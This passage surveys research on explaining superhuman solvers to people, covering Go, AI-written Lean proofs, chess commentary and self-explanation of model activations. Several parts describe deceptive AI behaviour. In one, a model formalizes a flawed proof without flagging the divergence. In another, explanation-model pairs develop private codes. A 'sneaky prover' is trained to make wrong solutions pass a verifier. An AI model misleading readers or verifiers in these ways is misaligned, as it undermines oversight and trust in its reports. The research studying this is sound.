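Ai and colleagues conjecture that a rule does harm when it comes from a larger set of possibilities than people can handle. MIPlain had four templates, two conditions and two basic notions, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Judging by the written answers, they put *n*, the number of clauses people could handle, at two for the online participants and four for the students, which gives about a thousand and a million possibilities respectively. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

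The limit on use is that an explanation can help only if applying it takes less effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure effort by counting one unit for every symbol a person has to keep in mind, so a board with nine squares counts as ten units (one for the board and one for each square). Working out a single move takes 34 units, because the person has to keep both the old board and the new one in mind. Applying the rule for winning in one move takes just as much effort as working out the move without it, which fits the lack of any benefit.

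The two limits fit the results, but they have not really been tested, because the value of *n* came from the same participants whose scores it was supposed to explain, and there were only three kinds of position to fit. The exact numbers therefore mean little. The general claim is more believable, partly because it agrees with earlier experience. Ai and colleagues recall that programs in the 1980s turned chess endgame tables into decision trees too complex for chess experts to understand easily. A later program limited definitions to about seven clauses, a common estimate of what short-term memory holds. MIPlain's rule for winning in three would roughly have met that limit, but it still made people perform worse.

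### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

These experiments lasted an hour at most and used simple games and puzzles. Professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for years, and records of professional games go back decades. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

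Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo beat top players in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and made them earlier in the game. Such new moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but became associated with better decisions afterwards.

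A long flat stretch followed by a rise is good evidence that something changed around 2016, and strong Go programs are the obvious candidate. But AlphaGo's games reached the whole profession at once, so there was no comparison group of similar players who hadn't seen them. Changes in training or in who entered the profession at about that time would also affect the figures. Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have" prompted players to break with traditional strategies, which may have improved their decisions.

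The figures also don't show what the players learned from. AlphaGo's published games contained moves without reasons, much like Roycroft's table. Later, players could run strong programs on their own computers, see an estimated chance of winning for each candidate move, and try a different move to see how the estimate changed. Querying a program this way lets a weak explainer find out why a move is good. An average over all professionals combines players who copied AlphaGo's moves with players who queried a program.

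It is equally hard to tell whether the players learned principles or memorised moves. Move quality is measured by a program's evaluation, so somebody who memorises the openings a program rates highly will score better without understanding them. New moves don't settle the question either, because a move can be absent from the historical record and still come from a program the player consulted before the game. Players were also introducing new moves earlier in the game, where home preparation is most useful. Better play in middle-game positions that nobody could have prepared would be stronger evidence of principles, for the same reason that shuffling the back-row pieces is a good test of what a chess network has learned.

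The Go results fit awkwardly into Michie's scheme. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, with most modern machine learning, at the weak level because it offers no hypotheses or explanations. An ultra-strong learner must state its hypothesis in symbols and then teach it, so AlphaGo cannot qualify however much professionals improve. Yet professionals very probably did learn from AlphaGo and its successors. Evidently people can sometimes learn from a machine without a readable hypothesis, at least if they are strong enough to form their own.

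### Fitting an explanation to its reader

MIPlain's seven-clause rule for winning in three was correct and complete, and it came from a program that had learned to win from such positions. A more capable explainer could not have improved the participants' memory, but it might have divided the rule differently. Ai and colleagues suggest starting with short sub-goals and moving to harder tasks over several sessions. Somebody who has practised winning in two until the pattern is obvious only has to learn to make a pair whose forced block leaves that pattern on the board.

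Their other suggestion is for the machine to work out what rule a person is following and correct it. In one example, a participant could have completed an island and won, but instead stopped the opponent from taking another island. A program inferred from this one move that the participant's rule was to block. Being told to check for a win before blocking might help this player, while another explanation of forks and pairs would not help much. Ai and colleagues had not yet tested either suggestion on people.

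To follow either suggestion, an explainer needs to know more about the reader than about the game. Ai and colleagues estimate that an explanation with three or four clauses would be manageable for the students but too much for the online participants. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also predicts that different scientists will need different explanations of the same discovery. The time available for learning matters too, because a limit measured in one hour is weak evidence of what somebody could learn in a year, and Go professionals have had several years to learn.

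Smaller steps help only if the solver's output can be broken into them. Nobody knows whether this is possible for the ending with two bishops against a queen. If it isn't, a grandmaster with a perfect explainer would be little better off than one with only the tablebase. A reader's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that the explainer did not understand the output.

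## Machine translation and shortening of formal proofs

The experiments with grandmasters, students and Go players measured what readers learned, while formal proofs allow a different kind of evidence. AI systems have written millions of lines of Lean, so researchers can measure how these proofs differ from human ones. Researchers can also let fairly weak programs rewrite the proofs, because Lean rejects any rewrite that makes a proof invalid.

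### What machine-written proofs look like

A Lean proof often establishes a small fact on the way to its conclusion. For example, a proof that a ≤ c + 1 when a ≤ b and b ≤ c might first show that a ≤ c. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) calls such a fact an *inline claim*. It is available only within the proof that contains it, unlike a named lemma, which any later proof can cite. The paper compares three libraries, including Mathlib, in which people review every contribution, with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review.

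The AI libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human libraries. Their median proof lengths were 22 to 49 tokens (roughly, words and symbols), compared with 10 to 17. Between 14 and 37% of their declarations were private, meaning other files can't use them, compared with at most about 4% in the human libraries.

Some of the difference comes from the purpose of the proofs. The Mathlib community's archive of one-off proofs, kept outside the main library, has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as the tidier AI libraries. People who want to prove one theorem rather than build a library apparently write in much the same way as AI. Subject matters too, since Mathlib's areas differ by a factor of seventeen in inline claims. But purpose does not explain the difference in private declarations, which are about as rare in the archive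 as in the other human-written code.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* measures whether intermediate claims make a proof shorter. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps to prove and the rest of the proof uses it three times. Without the claim, the proof would need three copies of those 20 steps, so the claim saves about 40 steps. If the proof uses the claim only once, introducing it makes the proof slightly longer. In a random sample of 96 OpenAI projects, 40% of the proofs were longer with their claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

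A second measure looks for the opposite fault, which is failing to name something that the proof repeats. Let *S* be the length of a proof after replacing every claim by its own proof. Let *A* be the length after restoring those of the author's claims that save space, and *G* the length after naming every repeated piece that is worth naming. The *realised share* of the available compression is

Σ log₂(*S*/*A*) / Σ log₂(*S*/*G*),

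where both sums run over all the proofs in a collection. If a proof has *S* = 800, *A* = 400 and *G* = 200, its author has achieved one of two available halvings, or 50%.

| Collection | Realised share, all proofs | Realised share, proofs without automation | Proofs that their claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
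| Sphere packing (AI-written) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison. Some Lean commands prove routine steps, such as integer arithmetic, by adding long, repetitive working to the proof, and authors cannot name pieces of that working. OpenAI's proofs use these commands more often than Mathlib's do.

These shares are easy to overinterpret, because most proofs have little repetition to remove. Naming the repeated pieces that the author missed would halve the length of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs. The measure also counts only identical repetitions, while a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that a proof applies to several different cases. The low shares therefore show that the proofs are untidy, but they provide little evidence about whether a good lemma is missing.

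*Compression is all you need* (2026) gives a reason to care about such lemmas. It argues that human mathematics differs from the totality of valid deductions in that people can compress it through nested definitions, lemmas and theorems. A paper from December 2026 measures how far individual theorems fall short of this by their *compression debt*, which is high when a proof spells out most of its reasoning on the spot and low when it divides that reasoning among named lemmas that other proofs can cite. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper's abstract, the researchers compared 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents with those of 51 human-led projects and with all of Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times longer. Both people and agents were less likely to build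 on theorems with more debt.

In the OpenAI sample, the median project has 27 steps per theorem, slightly fewer than the 29 in human research projects. That median covers every small lemma, while the factor of twenty concerns only main theorems, so both figures may be right. The main theorems may also differ in difficulty, since one statement can be much harder to prove than another of the same length.

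Machine-written proofs are hard to explain because they have many intermediate statements and few signs of which ones matter. In Mathlib, a lemma that fifty other proofs cite is probably important. But in two of the AI libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied, at least half of the text belongs to declarations that the library uses exactly once.

### From tactics to prose

*Informalization* turns a formal proof into ordinary mathematical prose. Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, do this in stages, with a small language model (GPT-4.1-mini) for the writing:

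1. The model writes a plain description of each definition and theorem in Mathlib, starting with those that depend on nothing else.
2. A program extracts the proof's *tactics*, the commands that carry out its steps. For each one it records the *proof state* before and after, meaning what the proof has established or assumed and what it still has to show.
3. Each kind of tactic has a sentence template, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]". The model fills in the blanks, with the relevant descriptions from the first stage in front of it.
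4. The program arranges the sentences in a tree, placing the steps that prove an intermediate claim underneath that claim.
5. The model summarises the tree from the bottom up, so that it condenses the proof of each claim before it writes the argument that uses the claim.

One of their examples proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first tactic introduces numbers r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s. The next adds the claim that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), and three rewriting tactics prove it by regrouping the sum. These three tactics are below the claim in the tree, so a summary can keep the claim and reduce them to a remark.

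The first author judged 1,242 step descriptions from 38 proofs and found 89% correct. Without the templates, only about 54% were correct, mainly because the model left out necessary information or added things that did not belong. Even with the templates, about 5% of the descriptions misstated the mathematics, or more than one per proof on average.

Hattrori and colleagues then compared the finished summaries of 17 proofs with the textbook proofs behind them. They listed about six key points for each proof and gave half credit for partial mentions. The summaries built from the tree scored 0.857, and those the model wrote from all the steps at once, without the tree, scored 0.833. However, a key-point score gives credit for what a text includes and hardly penalises invented content. Four of the 17 summaries written without the tree contained invented reasoning or serious inconsistencies, while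 none of those built from the tree did.

One flawed summary is about the greatest lower bound of the positive real numbers, which is zero. It ends by relying on "the prior conclusion" that the bound is at least zero, but that conclusion appears nowhere earlier in the summary. The missing step is easy to supply here, but in a proof that nobody understands, a reader could not tell such an omission from a real gap in the proof.

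The Lean proofs in this test were unusually well suited to the method because people had written them to follow a textbook. The claims were already sensible and in a sensible order, and the method only had to preserve that structure. It adds no lemmas of its own, so given a machine-written proof with hundreds of claims that each serve one step, it would produce a fluent account of all of them. A stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini would surely make fewer mistakes, but it would have the same limitation unless it did something other than summarise the existing tree.

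*MerLean* (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026) uses informalization to check formalization. The system turned three quantum-computing papers into Lean, producing 2,050 declarations from 114 statements. The same model then translated the code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original paper, so that an expert who cannot read Lean could compare the result with the original. In one unpublished manuscript, the system could not prove a lemma and kept adding it as an assumption. The back-translation showed that a definition lacked a condition the author had taken for granted. Once the author added the condition, the proof went through.

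Ren and colleagues reason that a model able to formalize the material should also be able to explain it. That is plausible, but if the same model does both, it may mistranslate a term when writing the code, then mistranslate the code in the matching way and reproduce the original wording. The names of the definitions could also reveal the paper's intended meaning, even where the code does something else. The one success they describe is good evidence that back-translation can find errors, but they give no score for its accuracy.

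*Explorable Proofs* uses Lean to make readable written proofs interactive. One of its proofs shows that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1) and both factors are greater than 1. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, and see that the proof fails at the step requiring both factors to be greater than 1, because x − 1 is now 1. The numbers on the screen come from running the Lean proof rather than from a language model, although a language model does match the Lean steps to the sentences. In a study of 16 people, those with the interface gave more correct and more detailed answers about the proofs than those with a chatbot. The system handles fairly simple theorems with numerical inputs, and it needs a Lean proof that follows the written one. Such an interface would be much harder to build for a proof that began as code.

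### Shortening behind a checker

Shortening formal proofs is probably the clearest test of how much a checker can compensate for a weak explainer, because a program can try changes without knowing why the proof works and keep the ones that Lean accepts.

ProofOptimizer (Gu et al., 2025) is a 7-billion-parameter language model that rewrites whole proofs and is trained using the shorter versions that Lean accepts. It was given proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover with a 32-billion-parameter version. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) reports that ProofOptimizer shortened these proofs by 87.9% on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and by 57.2% on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition.

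LeanPolish, Bourigault's own tool, relies on even less ability, because its basic version contains no language model. At each step that finishes part of a proof, it tries a fixed list of 15 standard tactics and keeps the first that works and is shorter than the original. It also deletes unused facts, removes code that never runs, and looks for nearly identical claims to merge into one general claim. Lean then checks the edited file.

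On proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, one pass of LeanPolish removed 19.7% of the tokens on miniF2F and 6.1% on a small set of PutnamBench proofs. Running it repeatedly until nothing changed raised these figures to 27.5% and 16.1%, since one edit often makes another possible. The samples and the averaging differ from ProofOptimizer's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On human-written proofs from Mathlib, LeanPolish removed only 0.27%.

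A program with no mathematical insight can remove a quarter of the text from proofs it could never have found, so improving a solver's output does not always require the solver's ability. But 51.6% of LeanPolish's accepted edits were deletions, and 47.6% replaced one tactic with a shorter one. Only 0.8% merged similar claims into a general one. Such merges are the edits closest to finding a lemma, and in Bourigault's tests they made no measurable difference to the total reduction.

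Easy cuts may also disappear as provers improve. LeanPolish removed 1.3% from AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition and less than 1% from the International Mathematical Olympiad solutions of another recent system, Aristotle. Perhaps these systems' proofs contained less waste from the start, or had already been cleaned up before release. In either case, a fixed set of edits cannot remove the remaining length.

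ProofOptimizer's much larger reductions could include some real reorganisation, because it rewrites a proof from beginning to end. How much can't be measured from the percentages, since a model can shorten a proof by finding a better idea or by relying more on Lean's automatic commands. Competition proofs are also far shorter than the ones people most want explained, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

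### Whether a shorter proof is clearer

Whether shortening a formal proof helps a reader depends on the edit. Deleting an unused fact helps, since a reader would otherwise waste time looking for its purpose. Deleting the intermediate claim a ≤ c from a proof of a ≤ c + 1 also shortens it, but most readers would rather keep that claim. Most mathematicians also seem to prefer keeping such claims. In Mathlib, where reviewers care about brevity, 74% of intermediate claims are used in only one later step, so they organise the proof without shortening it.

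Replacing steps with automation has a worse trade-off. If a line of Lean cites the theorem that justifies the step, someone explaining the proof can look that theorem up. A general command may be shorter but omit the theorem's name. Bourigault evidently saw this danger, because LeanPolish normally leaves an individual step unchanged if the proof's author named a lemma or set out the cases in it. She describes this rule as a maintainability preference and does not claim that the tool's output is easier to read.

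Length also depends on whether one counts the commands in a proof or the steps Lean checks, because a one-word command can generate thousands of steps. Mathlib contains a proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an eight-by-eight table of numbers, has determinant 1. With repeated pieces written out each time, the proof has 561,653 steps, largely because a tactic produced the same subproof many times. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052 steps but would not help a person understand the determinant.

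Shortening formal proofs is already routine. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 formalization projects in which AI agents regularly rewrite the code to make it more concise, faster to compile and less demanding of memory. Those goals suit a library, but shortening may not help readers much. In Muggleton and colleagues' experiment with family relations, a definition that saved five rules barely helped the students. An explainer would need a different target, such as how well readers answer questions about the shortened proof, which takes much more work to measure than token count.

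### A checked proof beside unchecked prose

Many AI-written results come with both Lean code and a written proof. Lean checks only the code, though readers may assume that the check also covers the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the code and the prose can be different proofs.

AI systems usually formalize an argument by drafting Lean code with the prose as a guide, then revising the code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Lean does not check whether the code follows the prose. If the prose contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

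Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but anyone who took the successful check as evidence for the written proof would have been misled.

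Their main examples come from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a function F whose average is zero, the lemma bounds the derivatives of the function G whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The prose version bounds the first m derivatives of G using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

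The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave labelled k has size at most about 1/|k|ʳ. Undoing the rate of change can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. With r = m + 4, the bound becomes 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all pairs k. With r = m + 5, as in the Lean version, the bound is 1/|k|⁴, which shrinks faster than necessary.

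Both calculations work, but Lean has not confirmed the lemma as OpenAI printed it. The printed bound, with four derivatives, implies the bound with five that Lean checked, but the reverse does not hold. A mathematician who needs the stronger version therefore cannot rely on the code.

In the second example, both the results and the arguments differ. To show that two solutions are identical, both proofs have to bound the effect of pressure around the edge of a large ball. The prose proof uses a published theorem about certain transforms, and its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof does not use that theorem, and its argument also involves the gradient of that difference, or how quickly it varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. Because the arguments differ, a reader of this page of the prose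 learns one that Lean has not checked.

A theorem can be true for more than one reason, so prose that departs from the Lean code may still correctly explain why the theorem is true. But Lean's check doesn't cover that explanation, so readers have to rely on ordinary review to decide whether to trust it.

Hattrori and colleagues write the prose from the finished code, so it at least starts from the argument that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues reply that somebody must then check that the new prose matches the code, which is the same problem in reverse. They are right that this method doesn't guarantee a match. Still, comparing two texts seems much easier than finding the proof. When asked about the torus lemma, GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes, although the question specified where to look and what to suspect.

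AI models can also fail badly at checking whether a translation is faithful. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. A Lean user who went through those statements could not find one without a fatal error.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, then states something trivial about 1/(n + 1). If the equation has a solution for every n, the definition is meaningless, and no program can decide in general whether this is the case. Lean may still accept the definition, because its standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns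 0 when the set is empty, so a translator can miss the problem. The result limits explainers less than it seems to, since a careful translator could state the existence of n as an explicit assumption and leave the question open.

A more practical fix is to formally check individual statements in the prose. For example, someone could write the four-derivative bound in Lean exactly as OpenAI printed it and use a prover to try to prove it. If this worked for every lemma, and a person confirmed that the formal statements meant the same as the written ones, readers would know that each stated step was true. A mathematician would still need to judge the sentences that explain why one lemma leads to the next.

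## Language models as commentators, and solvers trained to be readable

A chess engine can confirm that a move is good, but no program can check an explanation of why it is good as Lean checks a proof. Language models write fluent explanations but usually play far worse than engines, so experiments with them test how much a strong solver can make up for a weak explainer.

### A commentator that misses mate in one

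Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4o comment on chess moves with help from two engines. They first built detectors for familiar ideas, such as king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions for each idea. A simple classifier then learned to separate the top 5% from the bottom 5% using only the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero, which gave a concept vector for each idea. Commenting on a move takes three steps:

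1. A program measures every concept in Leela's activity before and after the move, and gives priority to those that changed most.
2. GPT-4o receives the position, the move, the engine's evaluation, the chosen concepts and a list of attacks on enemy pieces.
3. GPT-4o reasons step by step and writes a comment of about thirty words.

Five players with Chess.com ratings above 1500 judged comments on 50 moves, and also marked what was wrong with the incorrect ones:

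| | GPT-4o alone | With the engine's evaluation | With concepts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Completeness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Errors: illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Errors: immediate tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Errors: long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Errors: overall verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

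Comments people posted about the same moves on a chess forum scored 0.62 for correctness and 0.30 for completeness. Without help, GPT-4o solved only 56% of checkmate-in-one puzzles. So with an engine's help, a very weak player wrote comments that were about as accurate as the forum's and more complete. But forum comments are a low standard, and the list of attacks may account for some of the drop in errors about missing pieces.

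In one game, Black moves the queen to d3. On its own, GPT-4o wrongly praised the move for avoiding exchanges. When the prompt mentioned Black's passed pawns, GPT-4o wrote that the queen prepares to support the advance of the pawn on c3. The engine supplied the verdict and Leela's activity supplied the topic, but GPT-4o had to make the connection between the queen and the pawn. That connection is the reason a reader wants, and the system doesn't check it. The two kinds of error that did not become rarer were about long-term advantages and the overall verdict, and avoiding them also requires the commentator to combine several facts.

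The concepts also have the same limits as the AlphaZero probes. They all come from a list that people wrote, and Leela may not use them when it chooses a move.

### Correct facts and missing ideas

Programs can check part of a commentary. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split commentaries into small claims and had GPT-5.4 test each one with chess tools. For example, to check a claim that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, a tool lists the squares the queen attacks. If b4 is not among them, the claim is false.

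Across 325 positions, 22.0% of the checkable statements in GPT-5.4's own commentaries were wrong. That fell to 9.2% when GPT-5.4 could use the tools while writing. The error rate of the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 10.8% to 7.5%. With tools, the models mostly stopped putting pieces on the wrong squares. The remaining errors were mainly about whether an idea works, such as claiming a threat but missing the defence to it.

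Hebbar and colleagues also listed the main ideas in expert annotations of 125 positions. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of these ideas without tools and 44.0% with them, so the engine corrected its facts but did not improve its choice of what to explain. But DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 30.1% to 57.2% with tools, and the best result for any model was 60.9%. These figures are probably too low, because human judges gave more credit than the automatic judge, and explanations that were sound but different from the experts' received no credit.

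The study also tested an automatic judge proposed by Kim and colleagues, a language model that sees the engine's analysis. Hebbar and colleagues picked out 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable statements were wrong, and the judge gave about 40% of them at least four out of five for relevance. A language model is therefore a poor judge of whether a fluent explanation is true, at least without tools. The correctness scores in the table above came from people, so this problem does not affect them.

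### Describing an engine's plan to a player

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge a description by how well a player does with it. For each of 100 puzzles, Stockfish finds its best moves against up to three strong replies at each turn. A language model describes the resulting tree of lines in prose, and a player attempts the puzzle using that description. The test follows whichever opposing reply the player handles worst, so the description needs to cover more than one line. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position, where an advantage of one pawn counts as about 59%.

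Two language models served as both describers and players. Without help, o3 scored 0.622 and the much weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 0.195, while the engine's own play scored 0.877. In some trials the describer saw the engine's lines, and in others only the names of relevant concepts, such as "fork":

| Player | What the describer received | Described by o3 | Described by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
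| o3 | Concept names | 0.648 | 0.519 |
| o3 | The engine's lines | 0.813 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Concept names | 0.475 | 0.253 |
| gpt-oss-120b | The engine's lines | 0.580 | 0.619 |

A describer given only concept names had to rely on its own chess ability, and o3 did worse with gpt-oss-120b's descriptions than with no description. The two describers did about equally well when they had the engine's lines. This is fairly direct evidence that access to a solver's search can replace the explainer's own ability.

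However, this result is evidence about only a modest kind of explanation. The descriptions included moves for the puzzle the player was solving, so a player could follow them without understanding anything. o3 did slightly better reading the raw tree (0.851) than reading the prose. A test on new puzzles that use the same idea would show whether the descriptions taught anything.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on puzzles from a children's chess manual. When the opponent followed the main line, the students scored 0.452 without help, 0.573 with the manual's explanations and 0.604 with o3's. When the opponent could deviate, the scores were 0.437, 0.531 and 0.513. Both sets of explanations seem to have helped, but the students' scores varied too much to show which helped more.

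None of these three studies examined explanations of a move like AlphaGo's move 37. Their positions came from amateur games, textbooks, tournaments and puzzles, and strong players could already explain most of them, so the studies did not test the parity argument's main claim.

### Connecting a commentator to the engine's activity

An explainer could also read the engine's internal activity directly. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model with the same data and method. One received Leela's preferred moves and evaluations as text. The other also received 32 vectors computed from Leela's internal activity. An automatic judge scored the first version's commentary 0.40 and the second's 0.75. When the vectors came instead from a program that encodes the board but does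 not play, the score was only 0.29, so the gain came from what Leela had computed about the position.

The advantage persisted for language models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which suggests that a larger explainer would not easily make up for the missing information. But the text contained only a short summary of Leela's assessment, and a fuller account of its search, like the tree that Cui and colleagues supplied, might have narrowed the gap. Training also rewarded both versions for scoring well on the benchmark's measures, so the second version may have partly learned to produce what the judge scores highly. A small human study supports a real difference, since twelve skilled players preferred the version with access in 72% of 180 comparisons. They rated it further ahead on insight than on accuracy.

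*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which joins a small language model to a Leela network, with about 4 billion parameters in all. The language model first learned to use Leela's activity to answer questions about a position, such as which pieces can give check. Then, in each of seven training rounds, it explained the positions that follow its candidate moves, another language model merged those explanations into one for the current position, and QUEEN learned to write the merged version directly.

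QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's and more than 600 points above GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger general-purpose model. Leela was essential to this result. Early in training, the model avoided a serious mistake on its first move in 74% of tactical puzzles, compared with 10% for a version that read a written description of the board instead.

The explanations did not improve as much as the play, so playing strength alone evidently does not make a good explainer. On a five-point scale, QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 3.51 for considering the right moves, but QUEEN scored 2.76 for using chess ideas accurately, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing. But Bhaskar and colleagues accept the weakness and plausibly suggest that it arises because the merging step can pass on false descriptions.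 Stockfish filtered out bad moves between rounds, but there was no similar check on the reasons given for them.

QUEEN also explains its own choices rather than Leela's. The two chose different moves in 54% of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. In those cases, a reader learns little from QUEEN's explanation about why Leela preferred another move.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

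Language models can describe their own workings, which offers a way to compare the importance of an explainer's ability with that of its access to the workings it explains. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained several models to describe what directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity stand for. For example, if a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Each trained model received the direction as if it were a word in its input. An automatic judge compared the descriptions with reference labels.

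Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own directions, while Llama-3.1-70B, a far more capable model, scored 64 on them. The larger model's score rose to 74 when the researchers first fitted a translation from the smaller model's activity to its own. Another test scored descriptions of the target's complete activity at some point in a text by how well they predicted that activity. The smaller model led by 50 to 34, even when the larger one had the translation. So greater ability did not help a model that was less familiar with the target's internal format.

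However, the older Llama-3-8B described the target about as well as the target described itself (77 on directions and 49 on complete activity), presumably because the two models represent things in similar ways. Good explanation seems to depend on sharing the target's representation format, which an outside explainer may be able to learn.

The second task was to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change a model's answer. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect on its own answers exactly 83% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's answers 58% of the time. Qwen's advantage could come from having the same abilities rather than from access to internal activity, because a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer by working out the answer itself.

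*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) varied the size of the explainer while keeping Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The explainer answered questions about a text it could not see, such as what somebody's profession was, using only the target's activity after reading the text. A trained adapter translated that activity into a form the explainer could use. The scores measure how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones:

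| Explainer | Similarity to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself | 0.379 |

The smallest explainer has less than a tenth of the target's parameters and still achieved most of the best score, so size helped only a little. But all the scores are low, and part of each may come from guessing well what kind of answer a question expects. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) found that models describe their own activity better as they grow from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but there the target grew along with the explainer, so the result can't separate the effects of their sizes.

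These experiments also mostly test what the target had read rather than why it gave an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an explainer can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activity and then answering from that text. In chess, this would be like reading the position from an engine's activity and then commenting on it without using anything else from the engine.

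### When the explanation only has to identify the activity

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to explain a network's activity without correct labels, which are scarce. One model turns the activity into a written explanation, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. The explanations studied accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

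Some of these explanations identify things that influence the target. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet about grabbing a carrot, the explanation indicated that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, rebuilt the activity from the edited text, and used the difference to steer the model. It then avoided "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

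But the explanations also contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such claims do not become rarer with training. The reward does little to discourage them, because a false detail may help the second model rebuild the activity as well as a true one would. In tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models trained together developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

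An explanation can identify a network's activity without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the reconstruction worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

Both models in these pairs start as copies of the target, so the pairs provide no evidence about weak explainers. The approach also needs a target that already uses language. AlphaZero does not, so an explainer for it must learn the translation into words from outside the model, as QUEEN did with Leela.

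### Training the solver to be followed

The other option is to change the solver. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
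3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses by producing persuasive mistakes, which the verifier learns to reject in the next round. The helpful prover therefore has to rely on reasoning that the verifier can follow. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could learn phrases that make the verifier accept anything.

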